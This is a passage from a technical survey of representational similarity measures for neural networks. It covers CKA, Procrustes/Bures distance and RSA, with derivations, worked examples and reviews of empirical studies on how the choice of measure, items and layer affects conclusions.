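Procrustes distance as defined above still depends on size. Scaling both tables to length 1 removes this dependence and gives

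P² = 2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the smallest angle between the two tables that any rotation can achieve. The same identity links Euclidean distance and cosine similarity for vectors of length 1.

### Procrustes distance as a Wasserstein distance

Procrustes distance seems to require a search for the best rotation, but Harvey, Larsen and Williams proved that it equals a distance computed directly from the kernel matrices. This is the Bures distance, which comes from quantum information theory:

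B(K_X, K_Y)² = Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F(K_X, K_Y)

F(K_X, K_Y) = Tr[(K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½]

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and F is called the fidelity. We can think of a kernel matrix as a set of perpendicular patterns across the inputs (its eigenvectors), each with a strength (its eigenvalue). The square root of the matrix has the same patterns, with the square roots of the strengths. If two kernels have the same patterns, with strengths λᵢ and μᵢ, their fidelity is the sum of √(λᵢμᵢ).

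The theorem shows that B(K_X, K_Y) = P(X, Y) and that the normalised Bures similarity (NBS) equals cos θ, where θ is the best-aligned angle. NBS is the fidelity divided by √(Tr K_X × Tr K_Y).

The proof begins by multiplying out the Procrustes formula:

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Tr(XᵀYQ)

1. The first two terms equal Tr K_X and Tr K_Y, because both versions add up the squares of all the entries in a table.
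2. Only the last term depends on Q. By a 1966 result of Peter Schönemann's, the largest value that Tr(XᵀYQ) can take is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions.
3. The squares of these singular values are the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other leaves its nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so K_X K_Y has the same ones, and so does K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½. Their square roots add up to the fidelity.

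The Bures distance was already known to be the 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with mean zero and covariances K_X and K_Y. These distributions have one dimension per input. We can sample from the first by adding a new unit to the first layer, giving it independent standard normal weights w on the existing units, and recording its output Xw for every input. Over random draws of w, the list of outputs has covariance K_X.

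A transport plan then pairs random units that read from X with random units that read from Y, and the cost of a pair is the sum of the squared differences between their outputs. Every rotation Q gives a plan that pairs the unit with weights w on X with the unit with weights Qw on Y. The average cost of this plan is ‖X − YQ‖². By the theorem, no plan has a lower average cost than the one given by the best rotation.

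Each input stays matched with itself. The mass being moved is not masks, as in the network of Nam and colleagues, or examples, as in the dataset distances. A formula gives the answer, so there is no large transport problem to solve.

Because Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, which is a metric, it satisfies the triangle inequality even between layers of different widths, a case that classical shape theory doesn't usually consider. The equality also helps when neuroscientists record only 100 to 1,000 cells from a region with vastly more. As the number of recorded units N grows, K_X/N approaches a fixed matrix, so Procrustes distance divided by √(NM) also approaches a fixed value. This argument doesn't give the number of cells needed for a good estimate.

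### Two cosines that disagree

CKA and NBS are both cosines, but CKA compares the kernel matrices as they stand, while NBS compares the activation tables after alignment. Harvey, Larsen and Williams make the difference explicit by writing each as a distance:

CKA = 1 − ½ ‖K_X/‖K_X‖ − K_Y/‖K_Y‖‖²

NBS = 1 − ½ B(K_X/Tr K_X, K_Y/Tr K_Y)²

CKA uses Euclidean distance between the matrices, and NBS uses Bures distance.

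For example, suppose two layers respond to four inputs: a mouse, an elephant, a daisy and an oak. In the first layer, one unit separates animals from plants with centred activations of ±0.474, and another separates large from small with ±0.158. The second layer swaps these two magnitudes. The two kernels have the same eigenvectors, one for kind and one for size, with eigenvalues (0.9, 0.1) in the first layer and (0.1, 0.9) in the second.

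CKA = (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22

NBS = √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.60

The eigenvalues are proportional to variances. CKA multiplies variances and NBS multiplies standard deviations, so CKA gives strong patterns more influence. NBS isn't always higher than CKA, as two more invented cases show. In both cases, the two layers share some patterns, and each of the other patterns appears in only one layer.

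| Case | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and size, with their strengths exchanged | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| One shared pattern with 20% of the variance, 400 weak private patterns per layer | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 weak shared patterns with 90% of the variance, one private pattern per layer | 0.07 | 0.90 |

In the last two cases, NBS equals the fraction of variance the layers share, while CKA mostly reflects whether they share the strongest pattern. Timkey and van Schijndel found a similar problem with cosine in language models, where a few large units could dominate the score. A researcher who thinks the strongest patterns matter most may still prefer CKA, but a CKA of 0.96 doesn't show that two layers share most of their variance.

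Harvey, Larsen and Williams mention one drawback of Euclidean geometry, though they don't claim that Bures geometry is better in general. Continuing along a straight line from one kernel matrix through another can lead to a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no set of activations could produce. Some researchers optimize CKA by gradient descent, where such steps can occur.

### How tightly one score limits the other

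The rank of a kernel matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. If the ranks are r_X and r_Y, then

CKA / √(r_X r_Y) ≤ NBS² ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) × CKA

Both ranks are 2 in the four-input example, so a CKA of 0.22 means NBS must be between 0.33 and 0.66. If both ranks were 100, NBS could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1 for the same CKA.

The limits are this loose because they depend on the number of patterns but not on how strength is spread over them. NBS depends on the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, and CKA on the sum of their squares. For a given sum of squares, the sum is ten times as large when 100 singular values are equal and the rest are zero as when only one is above zero. At rank 1 there is only one pattern, so both limits reduce to NBS² = CKA.

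The rank-1 case also suggests that CKA is more comparable with NBS² than with NBS. Harvey, Larsen and Williams report that CKA and NBS can differ two- to threefold, and illustrate this with randomly generated matrices rather than trained networks. Some of that gap is probably a difference of scale, since squaring the 0.60 in the example gives 0.36, which is closer to 0.22. But squaring can't explain the other two cases in the table, where the scores differ in opposite directions.

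NBS is more closely related to the CKA between the square roots of the kernels, K_X^½ and K_Y^½. It is never lower than this CKA, and the two are equal when the kernels have the same eigenvectors. In the example, the square roots have eigenvalues (0.949, 0.316) and (0.316, 0.949), and the CKA between them is 0.60. NBS and the CKA between the original kernels therefore differ here only because of the square root.

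Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that a CKA close enough to 1 does constrain Procrustes distance, meaning that some rotation and overall rescaling brings the two sets of activations close together. Their general bound on the remaining error grows with the fourth root of the rank of the difference between the rescaled kernels. For the case with a CKA of 0.96, this bound is larger than the activations themselves, so it gives no guarantee.

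In the other direction, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that a small Procrustes distance implies a small Euclidean distance between kernels. The converse holds only when the difference between the kernels is concentrated in a few directions. This result concerns the distance between the kernels themselves, whereas CKA first divides each kernel by its length. In the last case in the table, the kernels, scaled to a trace of 1, are only 0.14 apart out of a possible 1.41, but each has a length of 0.10, so their CKA is still very low.

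### What CKA implies about decoding

The same paper gives CKA a more practical meaning in terms of linear decoders. Each input has a target number, and each of the two layers has a decoder, a weighted sum of its units fitted to reproduce the targets. The fitting rewards outputs that line up with the targets and penalizes large weights. The dot product of the two decoders' outputs, averaged over random, uncorrelated targets and normalized, is exactly CKA.

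A low CKA therefore doesn't mean information is missing. In the four-input example, a decoder can recover both kind and size perfectly from either layer. The score is low because the penalty on large weights makes the output for kind nine times as strong from the first layer as from the second. Penalizing the size of the output instead of the weights gives a measure based on canonical correlation analysis, which ignores the strength of each pattern. The two layers score 1 on that measure.

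### When RSA and CKA are the same

RSA with Euclidean distances starts from the same information as CKA, because the kernel matrix determines all the distances. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that RSA is identical to CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres each dissimilarity matrix so that its rows and columns sum to zero, and compares the matrices using cosine similarity.

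This holds because the first term in K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij is constant along each row and the second is constant down each column, so centring removes both. This leaves −2 times the centred kernel matrix, and the factor of −2 cancels in the cosine.

Most versions of RSA omit the centring or use a different comparison, and the choice can greatly affect the result. In the four-input example, the squared distance between two inputs that differ only in kind is 0.9 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. For inputs that differ only in size, the squared distances are 0.1 and 0.9. For inputs that differ in both, the squared distance is 1.0 in each layer.

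| Comparison of the squared distances | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine after centring (identical to CKA) | 0.22 |
| Cosine without centring | 0.65 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.32 |

The same two layers can thus appear fairly similar or somewhat opposed. The uncentred cosine is high partly because distances are never negative, and cosines between sigmoid activations tend to be high for the same reason. Williams gives an example with three inputs where CKA is 0 but the uncentred score is about 1/3, the lowest possible for three points in a plane. This happens, for instance, if inputs 1 and 2 coincide in one layer while input 3 is elsewhere, and input 3 lies midway between them in the other layer. Williams argues that centring fixes the inflated score but does not settle whether centring is desirable in general.

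The equivalence doesn't cover rank correlations, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyze. It therefore doesn't apply to the Taskonomy comparisons of Dwivedi and Roig, who used Spearman correlations and a dissimilarity based on Pearson correlation. But *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that the rank version of RSA, with Euclidean distances, also depends only on the two kernel matrices. Procrustes distance does too, by the duality theorem. If two layers have identical kernels, all these measures give a perfect match, even if the next layer relies on different units in each.

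### Agreement near perfect alignment

Yamins and Nayebi looked for conditions under which RSA and CKA agree without being identical. Their version of RSA makes a table of dot products between inputs for each representation, then computes the Pearson correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the two tables.

They first had to deal with differences that don't affect what a network computes. If a layer contains several copies of one unit, splitting the unit's outgoing weights among the copies leaves the output unchanged, but the copies make the unit count more in both RSA and CKA. If one network has m copies of one feature and a single copy of another, and a second network has the reverse, CKA can be as low as 2m/(m² + 1), which approaches 0 as m grows. With m = 9 it is 0.22, and the kernels are proportional to those in the four-input example. Two networks that compute exactly the same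 function can therefore have a CKA that low. NBS is less strongly affected, at 0.60 for m = 9 and 0.20 for m = 100, where CKA is 0.02.

To fix this, they put each layer into a canonical form before comparing it. The simpler of their two forms removes redundant features and weights the rest equally. The other form weights each feature by how strongly the next layer uses it, relative to how much is needed to produce it. In the example, the simpler form would give kind and size equal weight in both layers, and all the scores would be 1.

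After this step, the errors 1 − RSA and 1 − CKA are comparable near perfect alignment, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other, apart from terms that become negligible as the layers approach a match. This requires three conditions:

- The canonical tables vary smoothly in a finite number of ways around the target layer.
- Neither score's version of the target table is zero everywhere.
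- Any small change that one score fails to detect also goes undetected by the other.

The third condition is the most restrictive, because the scores discard different information. Changing the diagonal of the table usually changes CKA but never RSA. CKA stays the same when one number is added to a whole row and the same number to the matching column, although this usually changes RSA. Far from perfect alignment, these differences need not be small, so the two scores can rank layers differently even in canonical form. The proof also doesn't give a general value for the constants, so a researcher can't use it to judge whether a CKA of 0.95, for example, is close enough to 1 for the result to be useful.

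The canonical form also has to be unique, or the scores would depend on which one a researcher chose. Yamins and Nayebi prove that it is unique for almost all networks of certain types, but only by assuming that no systematic alternative description of the same function exists. They note that this assumption can fail when an architecture forces different weights to be equal, or when residual connections or attention allow other descriptions.

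## How much the choice of measure changes the conclusion

CKA and Procrustes distance gave very different results on some of the invented layers, but this doesn't show how often their results differ on trained networks. To tell which measure is wrong when the results differ, researchers need some other fact about the networks, such as how well they perform.

### Checking scores against performance

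In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA (a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis) on BERT language models and image classifiers.

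To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components (patterns of variation across the inputs) from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge the sentiment of sentences. They counted a distance as noticeable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

| Measure | Components deleted before the distance was noticeable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
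|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier started at 80% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. CKA responds last because the strongest patterns dominate its score. PWCCA responds first but fails the specificity test. Measured with PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

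Ding and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each measure's distances and differences in performance. The table shows four of their language tests.

| What varied between networks | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Linear classifier, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Linear classifier, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
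| Fine-tuning run | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentences involving numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

No measure came first in every row. Ding and colleagues favored Procrustes distance because it was usually close to the best. But the measures never differ by more than 0.12 within a row, while results across rows range from almost 0.9 to almost 0, and all three measures are close to useless in the last row. The choice of measure therefore matters less here than the kind of performance used as the standard.

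Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that it is often easy to change a CKA score without changing much about what the network does. For example, CKA is sensitive to shifting the activations of some of the inputs together. Suppose a layer has 100 equally strong patterns. We shift a group of inputs along a new direction that the next layer ignores, until that direction holds half the variance. If the new pattern is uncorrelated with the old ones, the CKA between the original and altered layers is only 0.10, though the network's output is unchanged.

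CKA also did worse than other measures in a more recent test. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reset single layers to their initial weights or to new random ones and measured the effect on accuracy. CKA distinguished the two kinds of reset, but it followed accuracy less closely than Jensen–Shannon divergence or a measure of disagreement between activations did.

### Telling families of models apart

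Another possible standard is that a good measure should give two models from the same family a higher similarity than two models from different families. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) used this standard in *Measuring the Measures*, where they compared 35 image models from six families, such as supervised convolutional networks and self-supervised transformers.

The measures tested were RSA, Procrustes, linear predictivity and soft matching. The last three fit one layer's activations to another's. Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection, while linear predictivity allows any linear mapping. Soft matching pairs individual units by solving a transport problem in which the units are the mass to move and the cost is the squared difference between their responses.

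| Measure | Area under the curve | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.926 | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | 0.899 | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 0.898 | 3.03 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.814 | 2.02 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a random pair from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families, so 0.5 is chance. The d′ column gives the difference between the two groups' average similarities, divided by their typical standard deviation. Soft matching and Procrustes are nearly tied on the first criterion. The areas may also depend heavily on one family, the 14 supervised convolutional networks, which account for 91 of the 125 same-family pairs. Some of these networks are closely related, such as versions of one network with and without batch normalization.

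Separating families is only one test of a good measure. A measure that recorded only the number of units in a layer would separate some families quite well, but it would not show how the networks arrange images. An accurate measure could also fail the test, because it should not separate two families that have learned similar representations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the criterion as a human intuition about which models belong together.

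The same group extended the test in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026). CKA did about as well as RSA, with a d′ of 3.91, while PWCCA reached only 1.55. The group found a similar ranking of measures in brain scans of four people, where the test was to match the same visual region across people and separate different regions.

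They also fused the similarity scores from all the measures into one network of links between models, which raised d′ to 12.42. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fusion method strengthens links that several measures share and suppresses isolated ones, which tends to tighten clusters whether or not they are correct. RSA alone roughly separates convolutional networks from transformers, whereas the fused scores group most self-supervised models together regardless of architecture. Either architecture or training can therefore look like the main division among the same 35 models, depending on the measure.

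### A test with a known arrangement

Family membership doesn't show how a network ought to arrange its inputs, but Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found a case where an independent measurement does. Vowels differ mainly in the first two resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, which software can estimate from a recording. When each vowel is plotted by these two formants, the distances between vowels form a dissimilarity matrix that doesn't depend on any of the systems being tested.

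They compared 27 representations with this map in 15 languages, which had between 5 and 28 vowel categories. Sixteen were trained or spectral representations:

- eight pretrained speech and audio models
- four audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound
- three standard descriptions of a sound's frequencies, which involve no learning
- the first four formants as a plain list of numbers

The other 11 were controls, consisting of nine untrained networks and an image model run at two frame rates.

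For each representation, they averaged the activations for all instances of each vowel and used RSA to compare the distances between these averages with the map. The median score was 0.900 for the pretrained models, 0.854 for the spectral descriptions and 0.502 for the untrained networks. The benefit of pretraining over the spectral descriptions is 0.047, or 9.4% of the range between an untrained network and a perfect score. The pretrained models also scored higher under CKA and Procrustes, by 8.7% and 6.7% of those measures' ranges.

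The measures also ranked the representations similarly, at least at first sight. The table gives rank correlations between the measures' rankings.

| Measures | All 27 | Without the 11 controls | Without controls, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The controls account for much of the agreement in the first column. If two measures agreed only that all 11 controls rank below the other 16 representations, and ordered the representations within each group at random, their correlation would still average 0.73. The second column is more relevant to choosing between trained models, but less precise. The 95% interval for its highest value, 0.91, runs from 0.64 to 0.98.

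### Changing the items instead of the measure

Khaous and Wisniewski then kept the measure fixed and changed which vowels they included. They used English, the only language in the sample with 28 categories, and compared one speech model with one spectral description. The gap they were trying to measure between the two was 0.0545. When they drew random sets of five vowels, the gaps from two sets differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the gap they were trying to measure.

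With sets of five vowels, the gap between the speech model and the spectral description had a standard deviation of 0.144. If the gaps were normally distributed, the spectral description would come out ahead in about a third of these sets. With 20 vowels, the standard deviation was 0.023, and such reversals would be rare.

Khaous and Wisniewski found that the average gap stayed between 0.054 and 0.059 however many vowels they drew, and they conclude that the number of items doesn't matter. This is true of the average over many draws, but a single study has only one set of items, and its result is far less certain with 5 vowels than with 20. Part of the added certainty with 20 is automatic, because any two sets of 20 vowels drawn from the same 28 share at least 12.

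Changing the vowels also affects the ranking of the representations. These rank correlations are for English.

| Change | All 27 | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| A different set of 20 vowels | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| A different set of 14 vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Procrustes instead of RSA | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| A different set of 5 vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With 14 or more vowels, switching from RSA to Procrustes changes the ranking more than switching vowels does. The paper's title is therefore too strong for rankings, but it fits the size of the gap between the pretrained models and the spectral descriptions better. Among sets of 14 vowels, that gap differs by 10.7% of the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, while switching measures changes the estimate by at most 2.7 points.

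Smaller decisions about the items also changed the results. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories raised every score, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03, so a strong speech model's lead over its untrained versions shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. In Polish, the one language where the spectral description was ahead, discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds cut its lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

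Khaous and Wisniewski limit how far they generalize these results. The effect sizes apply to vowels, and the results on choosing and merging categories come from English alone. The tests of short vowels covered only 8 of the 27 representations. Merging is irrelevant when each item is a single picture or sentence, although the researcher still has to decide which ones to include. The reference map is an estimate, and a consistent error in tracking formants would go unnoticed. The basic problem is still general, because every measure starts from a set of items someone chose.

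### Choosing the best layer

Most of the pretrained speech models have 13 or 25 sets of activations to choose from, one for each layer plus the input to the first, while a spectral description has only one. Reporting each system at its best layer therefore compares the highest of many scores with a single score. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that this inflates the pretrained models' lead by 5.2% of the range, or about 0.026, which is 46% of the median lead of 0.056.

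They repeated this test on dSprites, a set of simple generated images whose exact properties are known, so the reference distances contain no measurement error. The scores below are averages over nine conditions.

| System | Best layer | Same relative depth | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.466 | 0.561 |
| DINOv2 | 0.629 | 0.448 | 0.530 |
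| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

One trained model beats the raw pixels when scored at its best layer, but none does at a fixed relative depth. A fixed depth may be unfair, since the layer a third of the way through one network may not do the same job as the corresponding layer of another. Leave-one-out selection avoids this by choosing the layer using every case except the one being scored, and the raw pixels still beat every trained model.

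### Chance similarity in large networks

The same problem affects the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Raw similarity scores do rise as models become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tests how much of this rise would occur by chance.

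More capable models tend to have wider layers, and width alone raises CKA. If two layers have d units each and their activations for n inputs are independent random numbers, their CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.50 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.89 for layers of 8,192. Chance levels are usually lower in real networks, where activations vary mainly along a few directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the same rise towards 1 and a corrected version of CKA that removes it.

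Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, so the highest score can be well above average even if no pair is truly similar.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling:

1. They computed the scores for all pairs of layers and took the highest.
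2. They shuffled the inputs of one model, so that its activations no longer matched the other model's inputs, and took the highest score again. The same shuffle applied to every layer.
3. They repeated step 2 many times and found the threshold τ that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time.
4. They rescaled the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if it was below τ.

With a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score remains 1. This rescaling was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The table shows the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's capability.

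| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure is the fraction of each input's ten nearest neighbors that are the same in both models. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the layers are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their nearest neighbors increasingly match, but their overall arrangements of inputs do not. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the models match in which inputs are neighbors but not in how far apart those neighbors are. Video models showed a similar contrast between CKA and the nearest-neighbor measure.

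Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still positive but much weaker than before. The 204 pairs also share models, so, like the 630 pairs of tasks, they aren't independent. The evidence that the overall arrangement converges is therefore now weak, but these results aren't evidence against convergence.

Measures that focus on near neighbors may need more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilized with 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version that emphasizes short distances needed 30,000. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) reports that the effect of sample size on the variance of CKA estimates differs greatly between settings.

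### Equal scores from differently organized units

RSA, CKA and Procrustes all ignore rotations by design, so better sampling can't help them reveal a difference that is only a rotation. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested whether trained networks can match on these measures while differing in how computation is distributed across their units.

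Bertram and colleagues looked at the table of activations in two ways. The first treats each input as a point located by the responses of all the units, which is the arrangement the usual measures compare. The second treats each unit as a point located by its responses to all the inputs, an arrangement they call the encoding manifold. They compared encoding manifolds using Gromov–Wasserstein distance, a form of optimal transport that pairs points so that the distances within one cloud of points match those within the other. This method doesn't require defining a distance between points in different clouds.

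One study trained 40 small networks to classify handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training term made units that preferred the same digit respond more alike, so that they formed specialized groups. The table gives the average similarity of these networks to the 20 trained ordinarily.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized groups |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
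| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

For the first three measures, changing how the units were organized mattered no more than changing the random starting weights. But when each unit's contribution was estimated from gradients, the units that contributed to different digits overlapped less in the networks with specialized groups (0.407 compared with 0.463).

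The usual measures reflected some of the change when Bertram and colleagues made the extra training term five times as strong, with RSA falling to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936. The evidence that the two kinds of network behave differently is weak. On heavily blurred digits, the specialized networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the others 31.8%, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. The specialized networks were also slightly but significantly less accurate on clear digits, so the two groups weren't perfectly matched even without blur.

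In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons produced nearly the same scores as the whole population. For RSA and CKA, even a random 5% was enough. A high score therefore doesn't show that most of the neurons in two populations have similar roles.

Bertram and colleagues note that the digit networks were shallow and that the extra training term changed how sharply the units responded and how they were connected at the same time. They also haven't shown that Gromov–Wasserstein distance identifies differences in the circuits that networks use. Ablating the units would test more directly whether the two kinds of network depend on them differently.

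### What a careful comparison should report

These studies support several practices, some more firmly than others.

- **The full list of items and the rule for leaving any out.** Khaous and Wisniewski found that four summary statistics of a vowel set explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap, so reporting the number and spread of the items is not enough. Recomputing the result on random halves of the items would give a rough idea of how much it depends on them. The evidence for large effects comes mainly from vowels, but this check costs little in any field.
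- **How the layer was chosen.** Researchers can fix it in advance or choose it using separate items. If they report the best of many layers, they should say how many they tried.
- **A chance level.** Shuffling the items and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, corrects for width and depth together. This is the best-supported recommendation, because it follows from basic statistics and applies to any similarity score. Items that come in groups, such as several photographs of one object, need a shuffle that keeps the groups intact.
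- **Results from more than one measure.** Agreement should be calculated among the systems of interest, without controls that every measure ranks last. RSA and CKA are closely related, so a measure with different blind spots, such as nearest neighbors, makes a better second choice.
- **Ablation results, for any claim about shared units.** RSA, CKA and Procrustes can't support such a claim on their own.
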